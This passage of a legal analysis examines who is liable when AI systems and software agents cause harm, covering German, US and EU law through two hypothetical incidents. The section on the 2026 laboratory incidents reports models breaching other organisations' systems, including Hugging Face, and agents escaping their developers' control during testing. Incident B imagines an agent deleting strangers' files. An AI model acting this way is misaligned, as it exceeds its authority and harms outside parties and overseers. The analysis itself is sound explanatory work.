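In Germany, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held on 28 May that Google was directly responsible for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates. Two companies obtained an order against Google in the case without being its customers or proving fault.

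The claimants were two related publishing companies. When a user entered the name of their online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview that followed began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes. The system had mixed in information about other companies. The first source the overview listed, a warning by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

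The court relied on sections 1004 and 823(1) of the German Civil Code, together with the constitutional protection of a company's reputation. These provisions let a victim obtain an order against whoever is interfering with a protected right, regardless of fault. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and had to act only once it knew of an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had accepted that position for ordinary search results in 2018, because a search engine cannot check every page it finds.

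The Munich judges distinguished the overviews because Google's system had written an answer in its own words, under its own headings, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They also noted that Google controlled the algorithms and could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Google replied that sensible users know they should check the links. The court rejected this argument because a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because others could disprove it with further research. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

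The judges were also concerned that some victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious falsehoods could not sue Google either. This reasoning would apply to many software agents, whose outputs often combine material from several sources into something that none of those sources contained.

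The court granted most of what the publishers wanted, but only as a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. It awarded no damages, which require intent or negligence under section 823(1). Because these publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

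### Workday as its customers' agent

Air Canada and Google were sued over what their own services had told the public. Workday sells software that other businesses use to handle job applications. Its case concerns whether a provider can be liable for decisions that formally belong to its customers.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers. The federal discrimination statutes apply mainly to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

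In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let some of the federal claims proceed. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She said a supplier would not be an agent if its software merely applied the employer's criteria, as when an employer uses a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over 40. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

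Workday is a company, so the objection that a program cannot legally be an agent does not apply. Agency law mostly makes principals liable for what their agents do, but here the agent would be liable for discrimination in a task the principal had delegated to it.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling employers that it does so. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what the tool was doing to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for that discrimination. The Munich judges were worried about the same kind of gap in liability.

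*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends Lin's approach under general agency law. Control is the difficult element because employers cannot inspect the rules Workday uses to score applicants. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control an agent and does not have to exercise it, and that employers can override results, switch features off or end the contract. But a customer can end its contract with almost any supplier, so this argument alone would make far too many companies their customers' agents.

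Chang's test of how much weight the software carries in the decision is more useful. Under this test, a company is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates without scoring them. The theory does not cover a developer that only publishes a model for others to run, because no employer has delegated anything to it. Chang also excludes *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over an answer from ChatGPT. The journalist who had asked the question recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, so a human had still decided what to believe.

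Since October 2025, the definition of an agent in California's employment regulations has similarly covered anyone who exercises a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

The 2024 ruling decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. According to Chang, the intentional discrimination claims failed at that stage, but the disparate impact claims went ahead. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed age discrimination claimants across the country to join the case. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

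The case against Workday expanded again in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treated gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

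On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that a court could judge agency only job by job because each employer's recruiters decided whom to reject. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and almost 500 that had not. If the evidence bears this out, it will be hard to show that the software had much influence on the decisions. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday was an agent or that it discriminated.

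Even if Mobley ultimately wins, his legal theory would be hard to apply to incident B. It rests on statutes that make "any agent" of an employer liable, and people harmed by a deleted file have no equivalent statute to rely on.

### Making the program a legal person

A legislature could remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability by giving software legal personality, so that it could owe duties and be sued. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long term, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also asked the Commission to consider other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

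Supporters of legal personhood for software agents can point to companies, which are legal persons without minds or bodies. A registered software agent with its own money would give victims one obvious defendant, so they would not have to work out which of several suppliers made the mistake.

But a program has only the money that somebody gives it. Suppose the deployer in incident B had put 10,000 euros into its agent's fund and had no further liability. The consumer and the small firm would share that sum against losses of 83,000 euros, and the deployer would have less reason to be careful about what the agent could delete. A legislature could require a larger fund or insurance, but it can require a deployer to insure without creating a new legal person. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company has directors who run it and whom a court can question. A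 program may exist in thousands of copies, and an update may replace the version that did the damage before anyone sues.

More than 150 experts opposed the Parliament's idea in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because existing people and companies could bear the liability. The Parliament itself took the same view in an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI.

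A more modest proposal would let a program count as an agent in law without giving it wider rights. Deployers could then limit its authority, and outsiders could rely on the authority it appeared to have. This would help the retailer in incident A, which could argue that the program had no authority to order 10,000 units. The seller would then have to show that the retailer had made the program look authorised, which is unnecessary while the law treats the program as the retailer's tool.

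## United States: California's bar on blaming the AI, and ordinary tort law

California has moved in the opposite direction from the proposals for legal personality. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California may not defend against a claim by arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The state legislature passed this rule as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The section creates no new right to compensation, so the consumer and the small firm in incident B would still have to win under ordinary tort law. American judges developed most of that law state by state, long before software could choose its own steps.

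### The three parts of section 1714.46

The section defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system with a varying level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. In *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the definition to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. A restocking script that follows fixed rules probably falls outside it because the script infers nothing, but its owner could hardly argue that the script acted autonomously anyway.

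The second part bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bar covers the developer, a provider that adapts someone else's model, and the deployer, including a private person who uses an assistant at home. It does not obviously cover a shop that resells an agent unchanged. Because the covered defendants may not even raise the defence, a jury should never hear it.

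Under the third part, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The version the committees considered had no such provision. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its *AB 316* (2025) that defendants could still present relevant evidence.

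Its wording is loose, because it treats causation and foreseeability as affirmative defences, when in a negligence case they are part of what the claimant has to prove. But the reference to a "person or entity" may have a practical effect. When several parties contribute to a loss, a California jury gives each a percentage of the fault. A deployer can ask the jury to assign some of it to the provider, but presumably not to the agent, which is neither a person nor an entity.

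### How much the section changes

The Assembly committee called the argument that the bill bars "a theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. Both committees cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried it, although the airline never put its argument in those terms. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told senators that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. Claimants must still prove every element of their claims, although TechNet feared that the bill would amount to strict liability.

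The sponsors' better argument was that courts can be slow to settle questions of liability. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. A statute that settles one question in advance saves the first claimants from paying to litigate it.

The Assembly committee did say the bill could matter when an AI does something its owner did not want and nobody can trace the action to a human design choice. It quoted another committee, which expected defendants to argue that the AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". But the enacted section expressly allows evidence on foreseeability, so defendants can still make much of that argument.

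The deployer in incident B, for example, cannot argue to a California jury that the agent decided by itself to delete strangers' files. It can still use largely the same facts to argue that no reasonable business would have expected the agent to touch other people's data, since the job was routine tidying and the agent had done it for months without a mistake.

Section 1714.46 has more effect on the chain of causation. Careless defendants sometimes escape liability because someone else's independent act, such as a crime, came between their carelessness and the harm. The section should stop a deployer from arguing that the agent's own choice was such an act. It should also stop a deployer from comparing the agent to an employee on a frolic (acting for personal reasons outside the job), an argument the Assembly committee thought the owners of rogue AI might try. American law already treats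 software as a tool, so few courts would have accepted either argument even without the statute.

### Proving negligence

The victims in incident B have no statute like the one Derek Mobley is using against Workday, so their most likely claim is negligence. In California, as in the other states, they would have to prove duty, breach and causation.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who regard AI as useful to society would probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Claimants would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the norms for AI safety are still emerging.

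Calo's prediction fits the existing tests. Outside product liability, American courts impose strict liability mainly for dangerous animals and for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the current Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. An agent that tidies cloud storage would meet neither condition. Hawthorne's concern that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk from agents would therefore not be enough to move a case like incident B from negligence to strict liability.

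The lack of settled norms does not automatically protect defendants, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A claimant in incident B could similarly argue that narrow deletion rights and restorable backups are cheap and available, even if most deployers don't use them.

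Anat Lior argues that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light. This matches an old doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which traditionally applies when an accident would not ordinarily happen without negligence and the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it. The loss of strangers' files may meet the first condition. But neither the provider, which designed the agent, nor the deployer, which set its permissions, had exclusive control.

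The California case *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944) offers a way around this. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The state's Supreme Court let him proceed against all of them and left it to them to explain what had happened. Later courts have rarely applied the case outside medicine, and a developer, a provider and a deployer are less closely connected than a surgical team looking after one unconscious patient. But the reason for the ruling applies to them too, because they have logs that the victims lack.

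Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. In California, victims can collect all of their economic losses, such as repair bills and lost income, from any defendant the jury finds at fault. That defendant can then seek contributions from the others.

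### Is an agent a product?

Under strict product liability, the victims would not have to prove carelessness. California's Supreme Court extended it to bystanders in *Elmore v American Motors* (1969). It applies only to companies that make or supply the product, so the victims could not use it against a deployer that merely used the agent.

California also gives claimants two ways to prove that a design was defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the harm, and then the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second option would greatly help claimants harmed by an opaque agent, because the manufacturer would have to justify the agent's design.

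Whether an agent counts as a product is disputed. The Restatement on product liability covers tangible goods and other things that companies distribute in a similar way. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia sued its publisher. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be one. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial was not a product.

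The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed it.

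The distinction in *Garcia* should favour people harmed by software agents. Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, asked in the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* whether AI models are more like libraries or "active advisors or participants". An agent that deletes a file is clearly a participant, and a court can fault the deletion without judging anyone's ideas. Feldman also expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product. In incident B, the fix might be a confirmation step before any deletion, which would be easy to add but would make the agent slower and less independent.

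While the question is open, claimants' lawyers plead both strict liability and negligence. The complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), published by Tech Justice Law, includes claims for defective design and failure to warn under each theory.

### Deleted files and economic loss

Both negligence and product liability mainly cover injury and damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas storage site lost business when thousands of residents moved out. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the losses were purely economic, and it saw no workable way of deciding which of the many affected businesses should be able to sue. The court allows exceptions where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v Gregory* (1979), for example, a restaurant that lost business because of a contractor's slow work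 on its building could sue the contractor, although the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. The victims in incident B are strangers to the deployer and would struggle to show such a relationship.

Both claims may therefore depend on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If it does, the consumer can claim the 3,000 euros for restoring the files, and the firm can claim the income it lost as a result. If it does not, both could lose their entire claims, even if the deployer was careless. American courts have disagreed about a similar question in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated a computer system's loss of data and function after a power cut as physical damage. In *America Online v St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data is not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance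 policies, so neither decision settles the question for tort.

California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, avoids the problem by letting the owner of data sue a person who knowingly and without permission deletes it. But the deployer in incident B learned of the deletion only afterwards. Section 1714.46 stops the deployer from blaming the agent, but it does not satisfy section 502's knowledge requirement. The Assembly committee asked how claims requiring intent would work when an AI is the source of the harm, but did not answer the question.

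### The 2026 laboratory incidents

That question is now before a California court. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during testing, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* These incidents are legally simpler than most because the same company developed and ran the model.

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by knowingly accessing the platform's computers or causing them to be accessed. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely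 without merit".

The court may not decide the question of knowledge, because LASST was not the victim. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that diverted staff time can meet this requirement. But Section 1714.46 concerns harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that LASST chose to spend the time.

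LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action. There are other potential claimants. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. Any that suffered only financial loss would face the limits on negligence claims.

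Public authorities have been more active, mostly under consumer protection law. On 3 August, Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep its evidence. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. Delaware has since issued one, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

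The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026, *Scoop*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury to consumers, which may be difficult when the direct victims were other organisations. Deception would be easier to prove if a company's public safety statements did not match its internal records.

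California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is making that kind of argument in court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, apparently in the first state suit over the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The nuisance claim concerns rights that the public shares, so Bonta does not have to prove any particular person's loss. He argues that the company's practices could endanger critical infrastructure.

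Bonta is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, a court order changing those practices, and penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only 400,000 dollars. They would be far higher if it counted every user whom OpenAI misled, as California courts have sometimes done in other cases. The court order and the loss of profits are probably a greater threat to OpenAI than the penalties. None of this would compensate the owner of a damaged system, because the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages.

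OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that Bonta was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports. Pusateri's point could weaken a defence to negligence, because a developer will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm if every major lab has identified the problem.

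### Bills in Congress

A federal statute could settle whether an agent is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim for the harm they cause. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. In August 2026, Axios still described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main AI-specific law Congress had enacted.

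Other proposals would pre-empt state law, meaning that federal law would override it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already begun an inquiry into whether it could override them, which Bonta and other attorneys general opposed (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Bonta's suit a year later relies entirely on state law.

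A ban like the one the Senate rejected would threaten section 1714.46, which singles out AI. Ordinary negligence law would be safer because it applies to everyone. Victims would lose little if section 1714.46 disappeared, since they already have to prove their cases under ordinary tort law.

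## European Union: strict liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4(1)), so a manufacturer is strictly liable for damage that its defective software causes. American courts are still deciding whether a software agent is a product. Under Article 3 of the directive, member states may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules unless another article allows it, so a victim should have much the same claim in any member state.

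However, only human beings can bring this claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take it over. Claimants can sue the businesses that made or supplied the agent, but usually not the deployer, and they can recover only certain kinds of loss. In incident B, the consumer has a good chance of recovering the 3,000 euros spent on restoring files, but the small firm can recover none of its 80,000-euro loss under the directive.

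### Software, online services and open source

The articles of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) are brief, so courts will read them together with the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of the directive. Recitals cannot create rights that the articles lack, but they often settle what an unclear article means.

Under Recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. Otherwise, most software agents might have been excluded, because customers usually rent them and use them over the internet without receiving a copy. Lawmakers expressly included AI systems and intended courts to treat their providers as manufacturers.

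Under Recital 13, information is not a product, which excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and mere source code. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in *VI v Krone* (2021), when it refused to apply strict liability to an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to classify, because the chatbot is software but the advice is information. This difficulty doesn't arise in Incident B, because the agent deleted the files itself.

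The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The live traffic data in a navigation system is one example, and an agent's built-in web search would probably qualify too. Internet access does not count as a component, although a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

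Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent's code in an open repository is therefore not strictly liable for defects in it. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. The exemption is less certain for a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, because free supply can be commercial under Article 4(7). If a business builds a volunteer's code into an agent and sells the agent, the business, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

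### Who the victim can sue

Article 8 lists the manufacturer first among the parties that can be liable. The term covers a company that develops a product, sells someone else's product under its own name, or develops a product for its own use. The provider of a software agent will usually be its manufacturer, even if another firm wrote the program.

The victim can also sue the manufacturer of a defective component that made the whole product defective. For an agent, the most obvious such manufacturer is the developer of its AI model. If the developer and the provider are both liable, the victim can collect the full sum from either, and the two then share the cost. This eases the problem of "many hands", but only after the victim has established that the agent was defective.

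A provider is liable for a defective component only if the component was integrated within the provider's control. Many agents let users connect tools from other companies. Under recital 18, a provider accepts such a tool by presenting it as part of its agent, but not by merely making the connection technically possible. The provider may still be liable for a defect in the agent itself, because Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product behaves alongside others that people can be expected to use with it.

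Article 8 adds further defendants in case the manufacturer is outside the EU:

1. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside the manufacturer.
2. If the EU has neither, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, meaning a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch.
3. If the victim cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.
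4. An online marketplace is in the same position as a distributor if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller.

Lawmakers designed this sequence for physical goods, and it works less well for software that a foreign company rents out directly from its own servers. Nobody stores or ships such an agent, and there may be no separate importer. Large American developers often supply European customers through a subsidiary in the EU, which would give the victim a local defendant. Someone harmed by a small foreign developer's agent may have no one in the EU to sue.

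The list does not include a deployer that only uses an agent. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, or if it substantially modified someone else's agent outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service. Product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

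If the deployer in incident B had only chosen among settings that the provider offered, it would not have become a manufacturer, because the provider should have foreseen those choices. It could have become one if it had taken an agent designed to search documents, removed the confirmation step and given the agent the power to delete documents. Even then, the deployer could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the agent that the deployer's changes did not affect.

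### When an agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the victim believed. It concerns safety rather than quality, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes dull reports or misses bargains.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so a notice that an agent "can make mistakes" would not be enough to protect its provider. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as use by someone who isn't concentrating. If an agent asks for approval fifty times a day, its provider can expect users to start approving requests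 without reading them.

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This removes much of the foreseeability problem that autonomy creates in negligence claims.

But the recital does not make every harmful surprise a defect. The provider in incident B could argue that the public knows agents make errors and is not entitled to expect perfection. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate and does not specify whether courts should compare an agent with a careful person or with other agents. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists. The victim's best argument is probably that people may reasonably expect a tidying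 program to leave strangers' files alone, even if it sorts its user's files well.

A court judges the safety of an ordinary product as of its release date or, if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, as of the date that control ends. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so a provider that runs an agent on its own servers may remain responsible for keeping it safe as long as it offers the agent. A developer that publishes a model for download cannot change the copies people already have, but it could publish a corrected version. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as control.

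### Proving the case

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and causation, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling its existing records, and the court can require technical records in a form that a layperson can understand. The court must consider trade secrets and can protect them by limiting who sees the evidence. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

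In incident B, the consumer might begin by presenting a list of the missing files and the deployer's admission that its agent was tidying storage that day. The provider would then have to hand over test results and any operating logs it holds. The deployer may hold other important evidence, such as the instructions it gave the agent. But the deployer is not a defendant under the directive, which leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the consumer could struggle to obtain those instructions.

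The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The lawmakers gave an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that deletes a stranger's photographs while tidying its user's folders is less clearly a malfunction, because the provider would argue that the agent did what its permissions allowed and that the real fault was the deployer's decision to grant them.

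If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. For example, an agent that regularly confuses its user's files with other people's will typically cause files to go missing.

In complex cases, Article 10(4) also requires the court to presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point despite the disclosure and shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it, explain how the AI system works or show which of its features make the case hard. This is a large concession to victims of opaque agents, but its value will depend on how much evidence judges require to find a defect "likely", since national courts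 apply different standards of proof.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The provider in incident B might produce a log showing that the deployer had told the agent to delete everything in a shared folder, or show that a different program deleted the files.

The deployer's carelessness does not otherwise reduce the provider's liability, because under Article 13 a manufacturer remains fully liable even when a third party's act contributed to the damage. If its agent was defective, the provider must pay the consumer in full, even if a sensible deployer would have noticed the problem. It can then try to recover part of the money from the deployer under national law. Fault on the victim's side can reduce the compensation or rule it out, for instance when the victim neglected to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A provider may argue that the same applies to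 a consumer who kept no backup.

### The manufacturer's defences

Article 11 lists the defences, all of which the defendant has to prove. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or if compliance with legal requirements made the product defective. The maker of a component can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A model developer will often rely on this defence, arguing for example that the provider chose to let the agent delete files without asking.

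Manufacturers of ordinary goods can also argue that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) takes most of that defence away from software companies by excluding defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Recital 50 extends this exclusion to defects that arise through machine learning. If an agent was safe in January and began deleting the wrong files in March after its provider changed the model, the provider cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was safe.

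The most contentious defence concerns the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of release or while the product remained in its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company's ignorance of the research is no defence. The company also has to keep up with new research for as long as it controls the agent.

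Whether a defect was discoverable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Developers already know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a defect described that way was discoverable. A provider will prefer a narrower description, such as a failure that occurs only with one folder structure and one combination of tools. Article 18 lets countries keep laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, or adopt new ones for particular categories of product on public interest grounds. Finland and Luxembourg did not adopt the defence for undiscoverable defects under the 1985 directive, so an agent's provider could have a weaker defence there than elsewhere.

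The victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business. This helps people who learn only later that a software agent was involved. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, and under recital 40 an AI system's continuous learning can count as one.

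### Which losses count

Article 6 limits compensation to particular kinds of damage. The table combines its text with recitals 20 to 25.

| Loss | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's private property, or property used for both private life and work | Yes, except for the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
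| Destruction or corruption of purely private data | Yes, including the cost of restoring it |
| Destruction or corruption of data used for work, even partly | No |
| Financial loss with no underlying damage of these kinds | No |
| Breach of privacy or discrimination alone | No |

Under these limits, the consumer's personal files in incident B qualify, and the 3,000 euros is the kind of restoration cost lawmakers meant to cover. The claim is also worth slightly more than before because, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, victims no longer have to bear 500 euros of property damage themselves. If the consumer could have restored the files from a free backup, there would have been no material loss to claim.

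The small firm has no claim because it is a company and because its data was professional. A freelance photographer could claim for a camera destroyed by a defective product if the camera was also used for family pictures, but not for a folder that mixes work and family pictures. Lawmakers excluded partly professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, but people who work at home often keep work and personal files together. A single invoice stored among holiday photographs should not rule out a claim for the photographs, though a defendant may well dispute how to divide the folder.

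The directive may provide very little compensation for lost photographs that no one can restore, because they rarely have a market price and any compensation for distress depends on national law.

The retailer in incident A has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and the unwanted order did not injure a person or damage property or data. A consumer whose shopping agent spent 2,000 euros on the wrong goods would have no claim either, because the loss is only financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive's strict liability does not cover lost money, and that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

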